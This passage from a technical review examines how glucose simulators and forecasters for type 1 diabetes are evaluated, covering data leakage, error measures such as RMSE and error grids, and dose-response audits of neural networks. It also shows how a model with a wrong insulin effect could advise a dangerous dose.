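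Leakage occurs when information about the held-out readings reaches the model, which inflates its score. Overlapping windows are a common cause. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues cut their training data into five-hour windows that started 30 minutes apart, so neighbouring windows shared 90% of their readings. To avoid leakage from this overlap, they separated the training and test weeks before cutting the windows. If they had instead shuffled all the windows and held out a random fifth, about 96% of the test windows would have had an immediate neighbour in the training set.

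Filling gaps in the sensor data can also cause leakage. Emerson and colleagues filled gaps by interpolating between the readings on either side. A filled value then depends partly on the next real reading, so using it as an input to predict that reading leaks information about the target. They limited the problem by excluding stretches with gaps of more than 30 minutes.

Participants in the exercise study logged 44,133 meals, not always accurately. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues corrected the meal log using a program that detects meals from glucose and insulin data. This raised the total to 51,497 and left only 11,205 meals with their original size and time. The corrections covered the test days as well, so some meal times on those days came from the same glucose readings that the twins had to reproduce. The corrected log is probably closer to what people ate, but it may also make the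 twins look more accurate than they would with an ordinary log.

A simulator can fairly be given the insulin and food recorded during the test period, because its users supply these inputs when they run it. A forecaster that has to predict glucose before the next meal doesn't get this information, so the errors of the two models are not comparable, even on the same patients.

### Measures of error

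The error of a prediction is the predicted glucose minus the actual reading. Four common measures summarize the errors over n held-out readings:

MSE (mean squared error) = sum of the squared errors ÷ n

RMSE = √MSE

mean absolute error = sum of the errors, ignoring their signs ÷ n

bias = sum of the errors, keeping their signs ÷ n

If four predictions have errors of 5, −5, 5 and 45 mg/dL, the mean absolute error is 15, the bias is 12.5 and the RMSE is 22.9. Because the errors are squared, the largest one accounts for 96% of the MSE. The RMSE therefore reveals occasional large mistakes better than the mean absolute error, which describes a typical prediction.

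RMSE does not show the direction of the errors, which matters for dosing. At a horizon of four hours, *PhysioSeq2Seq* reports an RMSE of 69.4 mg/dL for a persistence forecast, which repeats the last reading, and 61.5 mg/dL for a neural network that feeds its own predictions back in. But the persistence forecast had a bias of only 0.3 mg/dL, while the network's predictions were on average 24.5 mg/dL too low. If predictions were too high by that amount instead, they would add about 0.8 units to a correction dose for someone with the average correction factor in the Manchester data.

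Error grids sort errors by their likely consequences. The best known, the Clarke error grid, was developed in the 1980s in response to the arrival of home glucose meters. It divides a plot of measured against true glucose into five zones. Zone A contains values within 20% of the true value, or below 70 mg/dL when the true value is also below 70. Zone B contains larger errors that would do little harm. Errors in zone C would lead to unnecessary treatment, those in zone D are missed highs or lows, and those in zone E would lead someone to treat a low as a high or the reverse. Researchers also apply the grid to forecasts, where it rates the risk of acting on the predicted value but doesn't show how the prediction would change with a different dose.

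Glucose-specific MSE multiplies each squared error by a penalty that is larger for dangerous mistakes. In the version that Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues used to fit individual twins, the penalty is 8.5 if the actual glucose is 70 mg/dL or lower and the prediction is too high, 6 if the actual glucose is 250 mg/dL or higher and the prediction is too low, and 1 otherwise. If the actual glucose is 60 mg/dL, a prediction of 90 counts 8.5 times as much as a prediction of 30, although both are off by 30 mg/dL.

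### Scatter plots and time traces

A predicted-versus-actual scatter plot has one point for each held-out reading, with actual glucose on the horizontal axis and predicted glucose on the vertical. Perfect predictions lie on the diagonal, and points above it are predictions that were too high. The left end of the plot matters most for safety. A point with an actual value of 60 mg/dL and a predicted value of 100 mg/dL is a low that the model missed. If the points follow a flatter slope than the diagonal, the model's predictions are too close to the average, and it tends to miss both lows and highs.

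A tight cloud around the diagonal is no evidence that a model has learned anything about insulin. Suppose that glucose has a standard deviation of 55 mg/dL, close to the median of 58 that Mujahid and colleagues report for the patients in OhioT1DM. Suppose also that a persistence forecast has an RMSE of 24 at 30 minutes. R-squared, the share of the variation in glucose that the predictions account for, is then

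1 − 24² ÷ 55² = 1 − 576 ÷ 3,025 = 0.81

A persistence forecast, which repeats the last glucose reading, would have a correlation of about 0.90 with the measured values and look accurate on a plot, even though it is the same whether the patient takes no insulin or 10 units. These numbers are realistic, since *PhysioSeq2Seq* reports an RMSE of 26.1 for persistence at 30 minutes. The error rose to 69.4 by four hours, so a long horizon is a harder test for a model that ignores treatment.

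A time trace plots predicted and actual glucose over time. The first thing to check is how far ahead each value was predicted. If the model restarts from the actual reading every five minutes, the two curves nearly coincide, even for a persistence forecast. A rollout of several hours from a single starting point is a much harder test.

The next check is the timing of peaks and troughs. The time lag is the shift that brings the predicted curve closest to the actual one. A 30-minute persistence forecast has a lag of 30 minutes because it reproduces the real curve half an hour late. While glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, its predictions are 60 mg/dL too high. The lag is hard to see on a plot of a whole week, where half an hour is less than the width of the line.

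### Lows in a pooled score

Low readings are rare, so they have little influence on an average over the whole record. Suppose that 3% of readings are below 70 mg/dL, about the share in the Manchester data, and that a model has an RMSE of 30 on those and 15 on the rest. The pooled RMSE is

√(0.97 × 15² + 0.03 × 30²) = 15.7

Doubling a model's RMSE on lows from 15 to 30 mg/dL, while leaving it at 15 on other readings, raises its pooled RMSE by only 0.7, from 15.0 to 15.7. If its RMSE on the other readings also fell to 14, its pooled RMSE would be 14.7. A developer choosing by pooled RMSE would then prefer this model to one with an RMSE of 15 everywhere, even though it is twice as bad at predicting lows. An error of 30 could turn a real glucose of 60 into a prediction of 90, which looks safe.

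Glucose-specific MSE makes larger errors on lows easier to see. If all the errors on lows are overestimates and carry a penalty factor of 8.5, doubling them raises glucose-specific MSE by 62% and ordinary MSE by 9%. Reporting the error separately for low, normal and high glucose is simpler and doesn't depend on the choice of penalty.

### Emerson and colleagues' tests by scenario

In 2023, Emerson and colleagues ran a detailed test of this kind on the OpenAPS Data Commons, records donated by 184 people, most of whom used do-it-yourself automated insulin systems. They chose 18 people whose software logged every insulin dose, which gave them about 1.6 million five-minute samples covering a combined 19 years. They compared three models: a recurrent neural network, then among the most accurate forecasting models; the Hovorka model, a widely used mechanistic simulator; and a hybrid network in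 which carbohydrate could only raise glucose and insulin could only lower it. Each model predicted the next reading, five minutes ahead.

The unconstrained network had the lowest median error in every scenario, including meals, nights, exercise, and high and low glucose. Overall, its median error was 1.9 mg/dL lower than the hybrid's and 3.5 lower than the Hovorka model's. Its advantage was largest during low glucose, where its median error was about 3, compared with 6.5 for the hybrid and 8.4 for the Hovorka model. All three models made some very large errors around meals, which raised the mean error there far above the median.

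The comparison favoured the network, because it had trained on earlier data from the same 18 people. The Hovorka model used default parameters and each person's self-reported weight, so the result is weak evidence of how well a mechanistic simulator fitted to an individual would perform. The alcohol and caffeine scenarios also had only 20 test samples each.

Emerson and colleagues suggest that the network's advantage was greatest during lows because many people don't log the food they use to treat them, usually 15 to 20 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate. Without that entry, glucose seems to rise by itself in the record. An unconstrained network can learn this pattern, but a model constrained by physiology can't reproduce the rise without the missing food. In a simulator, the pattern would be dangerous because a policy trained on it could learn that lows correct themselves and do less to avoid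 them.

The researchers examined what the network had learned using Shapley additive explanations (SHAP), which divide a prediction among the model's inputs according to how much each one changed it. Over the four hours after a dose, insulin made a small net positive contribution, as if it raised glucose. Its largest positive contribution came five minutes after the dose, far too soon to be an effect of the insulin. Carbohydrate made a marked negative contribution 95 minutes after a meal. Emerson and colleagues attribute much of this to boluses and meals occurring together, the problem of inseparable effects described earlier.

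The researchers used a SHAP method that assumes the inputs are independent, but insulin and carbohydrate were correlated. To reduce the problem, they removed two inputs that estimated how much insulin and carbohydrate were still active, so the model they explained differed from the one whose accuracy they had reported. The SHAP results are good evidence that a network can be accurate while confusing the effects of insulin with those of food, but weaker evidence about the exact size of the mistake.

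The researchers also tried two repairs to the data, but neither produced a network with both effects right. Adding probable unlogged meals, which they estimated with the Hovorka model, made carbohydrate raise predicted glucose in every hour. Insulin now lowered it for the first three hours but still raised it in the fourth. Removing days with unusual carbohydrate totals made insulin lower predicted glucose in every hour, but carbohydrate then lowered it too in the third and fourth hours.

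### An RMSE for a dosing network

To interpret an RMSE, readers need to know which values the researchers compared. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) reports an RMSE of 12.39 mg/dL for a deep Q-network trained on the first six weeks of OhioT1DM, tuned on the seventh and tested on the eighth. A deep Q-network normally estimates the total future reward of each possible dose, not glucose. Taku and colleagues define the RMSE as the usual difference between predicted and actual glucose, but they don't explain how the network produces a glucose forecast. They mention 30 and 60 minutes as possible horizons but don't say which one the RMSE is for.

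The study compared its deep Q-network with a recurrent neural network trained to forecast glucose. It reports the recurrent network's RMSE as 12.87 in one place and 13.87 in another, so the deep Q-network's RMSE is lower by either 0.5 or 1.5 mg/dL. The deep Q-network's mean absolute error is much higher, at 9.85 against 3.69. The study didn't include a persistence forecast to show how difficult the task was. Its confidence intervals treat the two models as a sample of two and don't reflect differences between patients. The interval for mean absolute error runs from −32 to 46, although this measure can't be negative.

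The abstract also reports a mean glucose of 80.06 mg/dL as a sign of good control, but in the body of the article this is the glucose in one simulated state, at noon, an hour after the last meal and the last dose. A true average of 80 would be alarming. Because the study reports 64.06% of readings in range, at least a fifth of all readings would have to be below 70 to produce that average, assuming that none is below 40.

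The time in range that Taku and colleagues report is not evidence of better treatment either. They compare it with 62.10% for the forecasting network, which doesn't choose doses, so the comparison can't be between two treatments. Mujahid and colleagues report that the real patients in OhioT1DM already had a median time in range of 65.6% under their own care.

The model's learned bounds also cast doubt on the RMSE. Taku and colleagues give them as 83.38 and 160.11 mg/dL when explaining a single forecast. A model with these bounds could never predict a low or a high. About 7% of a typical OhioT1DM patient's readings are above 250 mg/dL, and missing each of them by at least 90 mg/dL would by itself produce an RMSE of about 24. Either the bounds apply only to cases similar to the one explained, or the test didn't use ordinary glucose readings.

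The second possibility is plausible. Taku and colleagues report many glucose entries close to zero, which are probably missing values, because nobody could survive at that level. Their 1,191,753 records are also about six times as many as 12 sensors could produce in eight weeks. If empty entries remained in the test data, they would have been easy to predict.

### Agreement on glucose zones

*Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 conference paper by Basu, Kondrup and colleagues, reports that one version of its learned simulator was 91.31% accurate on real data. Accuracy here is the share of predictions that fell in the same zone as the actual reading. The three zones are below 80 mg/dL, the target range of 80 to 130 mg/dL, and above 130 mg/dL. The system uses Dyna-Q, an algorithm that trains a policy on a mixture of real and simulated experience,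 but the 91.31% doesn't measure the quality of any dose.

The researchers trained this version only on one virtual adult and tested it on one real person from OhioT1DM, using 1,911 samples. Moving to a real patient without any adjustment is a demanding test in principle, but each prediction looked only five minutes ahead, and glucose rarely changes zone in that time. Suppose readings are spread evenly from 70 to 200 mg/dL and glucose moves by 4 mg/dL in five minutes. It then crosses one of the two boundaries in about 2 × 4 ÷ 130 = 6% of steps, so a persistence forecast would score about 94%. The real figure for this patient could be higher or lower, but without it, the model's score of 91.31% is hard to interpret as an achievement.

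Basu and colleagues also discarded all readings below 70 or above 200 to match the range in their simulations. The zone they call hypoglycaemia therefore contained only readings between 70 and 80, and the test included no real lows. They also left out bolus doses, which they note may have increased the error. The model still agreed with the real zone nine times out of ten, which shows how little a five-minute forecast depends on mealtime insulin. When training a policy, the system runs its simulator 45 minutes ahead, much further than this test covered.

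They didn't use the real data to evaluate their policies, because the record contains the outcomes of the original treatment only.

### Matching a population's statistics

Some developers compare summary statistics instead of individual readings. This suits a simulator that generates random variation, because two equally realistic days can have quite different glucose curves. Mujahid and colleagues gave their generative network the insulin and meals of real patients from three datasets and generated four weeks of glucose for each patient. They compared the real and generated groups on average glucose, its variability and the time spent in each range. In the largest dataset, with 27 patients, the median time in range was 64.0% for the real patients and 67.3% for the generated ones.

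The study compared real and generated patients using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which looks for a consistent difference between pairs, and took any P-value of 0.05 or more as evidence of similarity. But a large P-value can also mean that there were too few patients to detect a difference. In the dataset with 10 patients, the median share of readings below 54 mg/dL, which indicate clinically serious hypoglycaemia, was 3.61% in the real group and 2.07% in the generated group. The generated median was 43% lower, but this counted as a match because the P-value was 0.13.

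Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues used a more suitable method, a paired equivalence test. It requires the researchers to choose in advance the largest difference that they would consider clinically unimportant, and a small P-value is then evidence that the real difference is smaller. Their twins passed on all three measures:

| Share of readings | Twins, mean ± SD | Real patients, mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|
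| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 75.1% ± 21.2 | 74.4% ± 15.4 |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 2.5% ± 5.2 | 3.0% ± 3.3 |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 22.4% ± 22.0 | 22.6% ± 15.9 |

The averages agree closely, but the twins vary more than the patients. If these standard deviations describe differences between people, the gap between a twin's time in range and its patient's must have a standard deviation of at least 21.2 − 15.4 = 5.8 percentage points, and probably more. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, so the result is better evidence for using the twins as a group than for relying on any one of them to choose a dose. The researchers chose the penalty of 8.5 for missed lows because it best reproduced the overall time below range in the training data. The test days were separate, but this tuning partly explains the close match in time below range.

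A simulator could pass either comparison without responding to treatment. One that replayed a patient's recorded days in random order would match the patient's average glucose, variability and time in range almost perfectly, whatever insulin dose it was given.

Mujahid and colleagues tested whether their generated glucose depended on the inputs. One of their methods, the Granger test, checks whether past insulin improves predictions of later glucose. They found that it did, which rules out a simulator that ignores insulin. But the test doesn't check the direction of the effect, so a simulator in which insulin raises glucose could also pass.

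The researchers also connected the simulator to an automatic insulin controller. The median time in range rose from 67.3% to 74.7%, and the time below 54 mg/dL from 0.40% to 0.79%. They consider this realistic because tight control often causes more lows in real patients. However, the patients in the dataset hadn't used automatic controllers, so the researchers couldn't compare the simulated results with real outcomes from the same people.

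### Faults that accuracy tests can catch

Despite these limits, a simulator should pass an accuracy test before anyone uses it to train a policy. If it can't reproduce glucose under familiar doses, there is little reason to trust it with unfamiliar ones. Comparing it with persistence can expose a gross misfit, such as a wrong unit or badly chosen parameters. *PhysioSeq2Seq* matched each patient to the closest of 300 mechanistic twins. At four hours, the twins had an RMSE of 87.6 mg/dL, compared with 69.4 for persistence.

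A simulator can score badly even when its equations are sound, though. Those twins were given no information about meals or boluses during the forecast and were assumed to start in a steady internal state, so their equations may not be the cause of the bad score.

Looking at the largest errors individually helps to separate these causes. On the 100 test segments that were hardest for all the models in *PhysioSeq2Seq*, even the best model had an RMSE of 183.8 mg/dL, mainly because of meals it could not predict. Other large errors come from the sensor. A jump of more than 40 mg/dL between two readings five minutes apart is more likely to be a sensor fault than a real change, and the researchers excluded segments that contained one. This makes the training data cleaner, but they also applied the rule to the readings that the models had to predict. In daily use, a model has to make predictions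 even when the sensor is about to fail, so its errors at those times may be larger than the test suggests.

Accuracy tests can also reveal that a simulator fails on new patients, if developers hold out whole patients and report the error for each one. Suppose a simulator has an RMSE of 20 mg/dL for 95 of 100 new patients and 45 for the other five. The pooled RMSE is 21.9, close to what it would be if the error were 20 for everyone. Listing the 100 errors separately would identify the five patients for whom the simulator should not be used to choose doses.

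## Tests that change the insulin or carbohydrate input

A fitted model can also produce forecasts for doses that the patient never took. In a dose-response audit, a tester takes a stretch of a patient's real history, raises the insulin or carbohydrate input, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the model again. If extra insulin raises the predicted glucose, the tester knows without a new measurement that the model is wrong. The size of the response is harder to judge because the record doesn't contain the outcome of the altered dose.

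### Forecast accuracy in 25 patients

Ibrahim and colleagues measured both accuracy and response to treatment using data from the 13 Manchester adults and the 12 people in OhioT1DM. They trained a separate network for each person on the first 60% of the record, used the next 20% to choose the best saved version, and tested it on the last 20%. The networks were long short-term memory models (LSTMs), which read a sequence step by step and carry information forward. Each received six hours of data, including glucose, insulin on board, basal rate and carbohydrate, and predicted the glucose reading five minutes ahead. The researchers trained every network five times from different random starting weights (seeds). They finalized the method using the Manchester data and then applied it unchanged to OhioT1DM, so the Ohio results are the stronger test of the method.

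The plain network, trained only to minimise prediction error, had the lowest one-step RMSE in both groups, at 7.00 mg/dL in Manchester and 5.02 in Ohio. The full version's RMSE was higher, at 8.86 in Manchester and 12.29 in Ohio. It had two additions meant to make it respond properly to treatment: a penalty for responses in the wrong direction, and masking, which hid 60% of the glucose readings in 40% of the training batches so that the network would rely more on insulin and food.

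In rollouts, a persistence forecast beat every network at both 60 and 120 minutes. At two hours, its RMSE was 58.9 mg/dL in Manchester and 58.4 in Ohio, compared with 64.2 and 67.9 for the plain network, the best of the six trained. Part of the gap arose because the networks had learned to predict one step from real readings but had to work from their own predictions in rollouts. The researchers therefore retrained the plain network on two-hour rollouts, which lowered its error to 60.1 and 63.5, still higher than persistence. Ranking these models by two-hour error would favor the persistence forecast, even though it can't respond to any dose.

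This result doesn't extend to all neural forecasters. Kushner, Breton and Sankaranarayanan, in *Multi-Hour Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, trained small networks to predict a single value up to four hours ahead, without a rollout. For 24 patients, the networks' RMSE at four hours was 43 mg/dL, compared with 69 mg/dL for persistence.

### The audit step by step

For each person, Ibrahim and colleagues picked 10 random moments in the test period and followed the same procedure with every network:

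1. Add 2 units to the insulin-on-board input and run the network two hours ahead, in 24 five-minute steps. The added insulin decays along the way, and about half of it is left at the end.
2. Record the change in predicted glucose between the start and the end of the two hours.
3. Repeat with 4, 6, 10 and 15 units, and average the results for each dose over the 10 moments.
4. Fit a straight line through the five averages. Its slope is the change in predicted glucose for each extra unit, so it should be negative.

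About 1 in 20 recorded boluses was at least as big as the largest dose. The table gives the average slopes and the rollout errors, with Manchester first and Ohio second in each cell.

| Model | RMSE at 5 min | RMSE at 60 min | RMSE at 120 min | Slope, mg/dL per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 6.6 / 6.7 | 41.1 / 39.5 | 58.9 / 58.4 | 0 by design |
| Plain network | 6.6 / 5.9 | 43.0 / 40.2 | 64.2 / 67.9 | −1.98 / −0.52 |
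| Masking only | 8.5 / 13.7 | 45.5 / 51.7 | 66.4 / 73.0 | +0.07 / +1.70 |
| Penalty only | 6.9 / 6.3 | 49.0 / 54.5 | 75.0 / 88.1 | −7.06 / −7.27 |
| Full version (both) | 8.2 / 13.2 | 46.3 / 52.1 | 69.3 / 72.5 | −5.24 / −3.37 |

The plain network's average slope had the right sign, but on the Ohio data it was so shallow that 10 extra units of insulin lowered predicted glucose by only about 5 mg/dL. The direction of the effect also differed between people. Insulin raised predicted glucose in 6 of the 25 plain networks, in 11 of those with masking only, and in 1 of the full versions. Masking was meant to make the networks use the insulin input, but without the penalty, many of them had the effect reversed.

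The full version had a significantly better slope than masking alone in both groups. Its advantage over the plain network was significant in Ohio (p = 0.042) but not in Manchester (p = 0.115), and the researchers found no explanation for the difference.

The researchers also reported the share of doses after which predicted glucose fell, which is a weaker measure. If glucose starts high, the network may predict a drift back to normal after every dose, even if insulin has no effect in the model. The slope avoids this problem because the drift is the same for all five doses. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they compared each run with one that had no added insulin.

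The carbohydrate audit used the same moments and added 15, 30, 60 or 90 grams. The researchers checked whether the predicted change in glucose rose at each of the three steps up in meal size. The full version failed on average 0.11 of the three steps in Manchester and 0.15 in Ohio. The plain network failed 0.77 and 0.30, and masking alone failed 0.94 and 0.90.

### A penalty for the wrong direction

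The penalty works by running each training example through the network again with half as much insulin on board added, and then once more with half as much carbohydrate added. Let f be the original forecast, f_ins the forecast with 1.5 times the insulin on board, and f_carb the forecast with 1.5 times the carbohydrate on board. The training minimises

MSE + 0.1 × [average of max(0, f_ins − f) + average of max(0, f − f_carb)]

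If the extra insulin raises a forecast from 150 to 154, the formula penalises the network for the difference of 4. If the forecast stays at 150, or falls to 149 or 110, the penalty is zero. A network that ignores insulin therefore incurs no insulin penalty. When a forecast does fall, the penalty does not depend on whether the fall is the right size.

The penalty is also easy to implement wrongly. Networks usually receive each input as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. If insulin on board averages 2 units with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 1 unit becomes −0.5. Multiplying that by 1.5 to represent an increase gives −0.75, which stands for 0.5 units, half the original insulin. The penalty would train the network on the wrong direction of insulin's effect whenever insulin on board was below average. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by increasing the insulin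 in real units before converting it.

They attribute the loss of accuracy to adding physiological structure, but the table suggests that masking caused most of the loss at five minutes. With the penalty alone, the error was 6.9 in Manchester and 6.3 in Ohio, close to the plain network's 6.6 and 5.9. With masking alone, it was 8.5 and 13.7. The penalty reduced accuracy more later in the rollout, and at two hours the penalty-only network had the highest error of all the networks, at 75.0 and 88.1.

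The same network also had the steepest slopes. In an unplanned comparison, they were significantly steeper than the full version's in both groups. So the penalty, not masking, produced the stronger response to insulin. But a steeper slope isn't necessarily more accurate. The penalty applies to single five-minute predictions and doesn't control the total response over 24 of them.

The slope also depended on the penalty's weight. Doubling the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 changed the full version's slope from −3.37 to −4.38 in Ohio and from −5.24 to −4.90 in Manchester. The patients' real sensitivity to insulin did not change, so at least part of the response came from a training setting.

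### Two networks with nearly equal accuracy

The form of the insulin input also matters. When Ibrahim and colleagues replaced insulin on board with the raw bolus, which appears in the data for only five minutes, the full version's slope shrank by about half. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) bases its whole comparison on this difference.

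One study trained two LSTMs on six weeks of data from one woman in OhioT1DM and tested them on her last 10 days. The first network received insulin and carbohydrate as the patient's devices logged them. The second received estimates of how much of each had yet to act, calculated from fixed curves that assumed insulin lasts six hours. The network with raw inputs had an RMSE of 21.43 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 33.16 at 60 minutes, compared with 21.67 and 33.45 for the network with the curves. The time lags were also the same, so the usual measures gave no reason to prefer the network with the curves.

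### What SHAP values measure

Prendin and colleagues then examined both networks with SHAP, which Emerson and colleagues also used on their forecasting network. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. It builds on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. With two inputs, glucose and insulin, the contribution of insulin is

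½ × [v(insulin) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(glucose and insulin) − v(glucose)]

The first bracket is the change in the prediction from learning the insulin dose before the glucose level, and the second is the change from learning it afterwards. With more inputs, SHAP averages this change over every possible order. For a linear model with unrelated inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the input minus its average. If insulin lowers glucose in the model, an above-average dose therefore gets a negative value.

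SHAP values can be misleading when inputs are related. Suppose a model's average prediction is 150 mg/dL. It rises to 165 if we know only that the patient has just taken a large insulin dose, because large doses tend to accompany high glucose. It is 200 if we know only that glucose is high, and 190 if we know both. Insulin's SHAP value is then ½ × 15 + ½ × (−10) = +2.5, even though the dose lowers the prediction by 10 at a given glucose level. A positive SHAP value for insulin is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but not proof that its insulin effect is reversed. Prendin and colleagues also warn that SHAP doesn't identify causes. If a patient often exercises after eating, carbohydrate can get a low or negative value.

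In the network with raw inputs, high insulin raised the prediction at both 30 and 60 minutes. In the network with the curves, insulin mostly lowered the prediction and carbohydrate mostly raised it. Current glucose was the most important input in both networks, which helps explain why their accuracy was so similar.

### The correction doses that each network advised

Prendin and colleagues next used each network to choose correction doses, which is a more direct test of its response to insulin. Starting two hours after a meal, whenever glucose was above 180 mg/dL, a program tried a range of doses and selected the one that minimised

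(predicted glucose − 120)² + 10 × dose²

The researchers applied it to five eight-hour periods after meals. With the network that had raw inputs, the recommended dose was zero in all five. The formula gives this result when insulin raises predicted glucose, because any dose would move a high forecast further from 120. With the other network, the median recommended dose was 4.3 units using the 30-minute forecast and 2.4 units using the 60-minute forecast.

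To estimate the effect of these doses, the researchers re-simulated each period with ReplayBG, the mechanistic twin described earlier. The median time in range rose from 60.9% to 80.7% with the 30-minute forecast and to 79.2% with the 60-minute forecast, and the median time below range stayed at zero. These outcomes are themselves simulated, so the improvement, unlike the difference in the advised doses, depends on ReplayBG modeling the effect of insulin correctly.

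A test on one patient and five meals can prove that simulators with nearly equal accuracy can produce opposite advice, but it can't estimate how often this happens. The researchers chose this patient because she recorded her meals and insulin more completely than the other 11 people in the dataset, one of whom logged only 31 of at least 141 expected meals. The researchers also excluded periods with further food or correction doses, so the test covered unusually simple situations.

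In these periods, the reversed effect only caused missed corrections. It could do more harm if the program also acted on low forecasts. If the forecast without a dose were 80 mg/dL and each unit raised it by 5 mg/dL in the model, the same formula would choose 5.7 units to bring glucose up towards 120 mg/dL. Prendin and colleagues' program avoided this by running only when glucose was above 180 mg/dL.

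### Building the direction into the network

A penalty discourages the wrong direction but doesn't rule it out, as the one full version with a reversed slope shows. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, restricted the network's weights instead. Each unit in their networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. They gave insulin its own units in the first layer and allowed no positive weights on the insulin inputs and no negative weights in the later layers, so more insulin can never raise the forecast. Whenever training pushed a weight past its limit, they reset it to zero.

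They compared this network with two others, one ordinary and one with separate insulin units but no restriction on its weights. All three predicted glucose an hour ahead from the last 30 minutes of glucose and insulin data. The restricted and ordinary networks each had an RMSE of 46 mg/dL and the third had 47, compared with 56 for persistence. The restriction therefore barely affected accuracy on these data, which excluded any period with a meal between the inputs and the predicted reading.

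An audit such as Ibrahim and colleagues' tests a sample of moments and doses, so it can miss failures elsewhere. Kushner and colleagues used a formal check that covers every input within set limits. They gave two copies of a network the same inputs, except that one copy received up to 0.1 units more insulin at a single time. An optimisation program then searched for the most the extra insulin could raise the glucose forecast. The search covered glucose values from 40 to 400 mg/dL, with changes of no more than 25 mg/dL in five minutes, and tested doses of up to 5 units. If the largest possible rise is zero or less, the network responds to the extra insulin in the right direction everywhere within those limits.

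The restricted network passed, and the other two failed badly. In the worst cases, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the forecast by about 25 mg/dL, or 250 mg/dL per unit. Some of these cases were unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the search using 10,800 glucose histories from real patients and found nearly the same maximum errors. In one history, glucose fell from 81 to 43 mg/dL within half an hour. Increasing the dose taken 15 minutes before the end of that history from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the forecast from 181 to 208 mg/dL. A controller relying on that network could respond to a dangerous low by giving more insulin.

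The guarantee is limited because the output of each insulin unit in the network falls as the dose rises but can't fall below zero. Once every insulin unit has reached zero, a larger dose no longer changes the forecast, so a dose of 10 units could look no more dangerous than a dose of 5. The training data do little to prevent this, since 98% of the insulin values were below 0.1 units. The restricted network also responded less strongly to insulin than the other two.

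The guarantee also applies only to a single prediction and may not hold over a rollout. Extra insulin lowers the first predicted value, which then becomes part of the glucose history. The first-layer weights on glucose are unrestricted, so a lower past value could raise a later forecast and undo the effect.

### A correct sign with the wrong size

A model can pass every test of direction and still advise an overdose, as the earlier model with an insulin effect of 25 instead of 40 would. The table shows how the danger grows with the size of the error. It assumes a patient with a glucose of 220 mg/dL, a target of 120, no food or insulin still to act, and the Manchester average correction factor of 32.1 mg/dL per unit:

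| Insulin effect in the model | Dose | Predicted glucose | Actual glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.1 mg/dL per unit (correct) | 3.1 units | 120 | 120 |
| 25.7 (20% too weak) | 3.9 units | 120 | 95 |
| 19.3 (40% too weak) | 5.2 units | 120 | 53 |
| 16.1 (50% too weak) | 6.2 units | 120 | 20 |

The last two doses would cause clinically serious hypoglycaemia, and the last could be fatal. The margin for error shrinks as the starting glucose rises, because the planned fall is larger. If the simulated insulin effect is 25% too weak, the planned dose would bring this patient from 220 to 87, which is safe, but from 300 to 60, which is not.

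Larger errors occur in practice. *PMB-NN* (Zhang, Que and Wang, 2026) trained several forecasters on data from 25 people who used automated insulin delivery. The test added a 2-unit correction dose when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, and a model passed if its forecast fell or stayed the same. An LSTM passed in 1% of cases and a GRU, another recurrent network, in 11%. A hybrid network, trained to agree with both the data and a set of physiological equations, passed in 85%. Its accuracy was similar to the others'. With basal insulin records available, the mean absolute error at 30 minutes was 16.2 mg/dL for the hybrid, 15.8 for the GRU and 17.5 for the LSTM.

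But the 2 units lowered the hybrid's one-hour forecast by a median of only 3.9 mg/dL. Under the decay rate that Zhang and colleagues assumed, about 22% of a dose has acted after an hour. For someone with a correction factor of 32.1, 2 units should lower glucose by about 14 mg/dL in that hour, more than three times as much. The comparison is rough because these were different patients, whose correction factors may differ. The test also counts an unchanged forecast as a pass, so a network that ignored insulin would have scored 100%.

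The result also depends on which input the tester changes. When Zhang and colleagues added 2 units only to the insulin-on-board input, without entering a new bolus, the hybrid's forecast fell by just 0.36 mg/dL. An audit should therefore change the inputs as a real dose would, including every quantity the software calculates from the dose.

### Judging the size of a response

Large test doses could explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' slopes also look too shallow. With half of the insulin used up after two hours, a correction factor of 32.1 implies a fall of about 16 mg/dL per unit, three times the full version's slope in Manchester. At that rate, 15 units would lower glucose by more than 230 mg/dL, which is impossible from a normal starting level. The Manchester group's average glucose was 157, and many sensors report nothing below 40. If we start at 157 and stop every fall at 40, even a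 perfect model would have a fitted slope of only about −6.4. Large doses can expose a reversed effect, but they hide errors in its size. Doses of 1 or 2 units from a high starting glucose would test the size better.

The right size also differs from person to person. Correction factors in the Manchester group ranged from 14.0 to 72.7 mg/dL per unit. A simulator that used the average for everyone would predict that 3.1 units lowers glucose by 100 mg/dL. That dose would lower glucose by about 44 mg/dL in the least sensitive person, but would be enough to lower it by 226 mg/dL in the most sensitive, who would need emergency treatment if they started at 220 mg/dL.

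A digital twin should capture this difference, but Ibrahim and colleagues found little sign that theirs did. Across the 13 Manchester patients, the correlation between a person's correction factor and the slope of their network was weak (0.16, p = 0.60). The test could easily have missed a real relationship, because there were so few patients and the doses were large enough to flatten the slopes. The result still provides no support for using the networks to set individual doses.

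### Timing and the choice of dose

Even a model with the right total insulin effect can lead to an overdose if the planner uses a forecast that ends too early. Suppose the patient with a correction factor of 32.1 will have a glucose of 220 mg/dL in an hour without a correction. If 22% of a dose acts within that hour, each unit lowers the one-hour forecast by 7.1 mg/dL. Prendin and colleagues' formula then gives 11.8 units, almost four times the 3.1 that the patient needs, because most of the fall comes after the forecast ends. Their network recommended much smaller doses, so its predicted response to insulin probably followed a different time course. An audit should therefore compare the predicted curve with the known action of insulin at several times, for as long as the insulin lasts.

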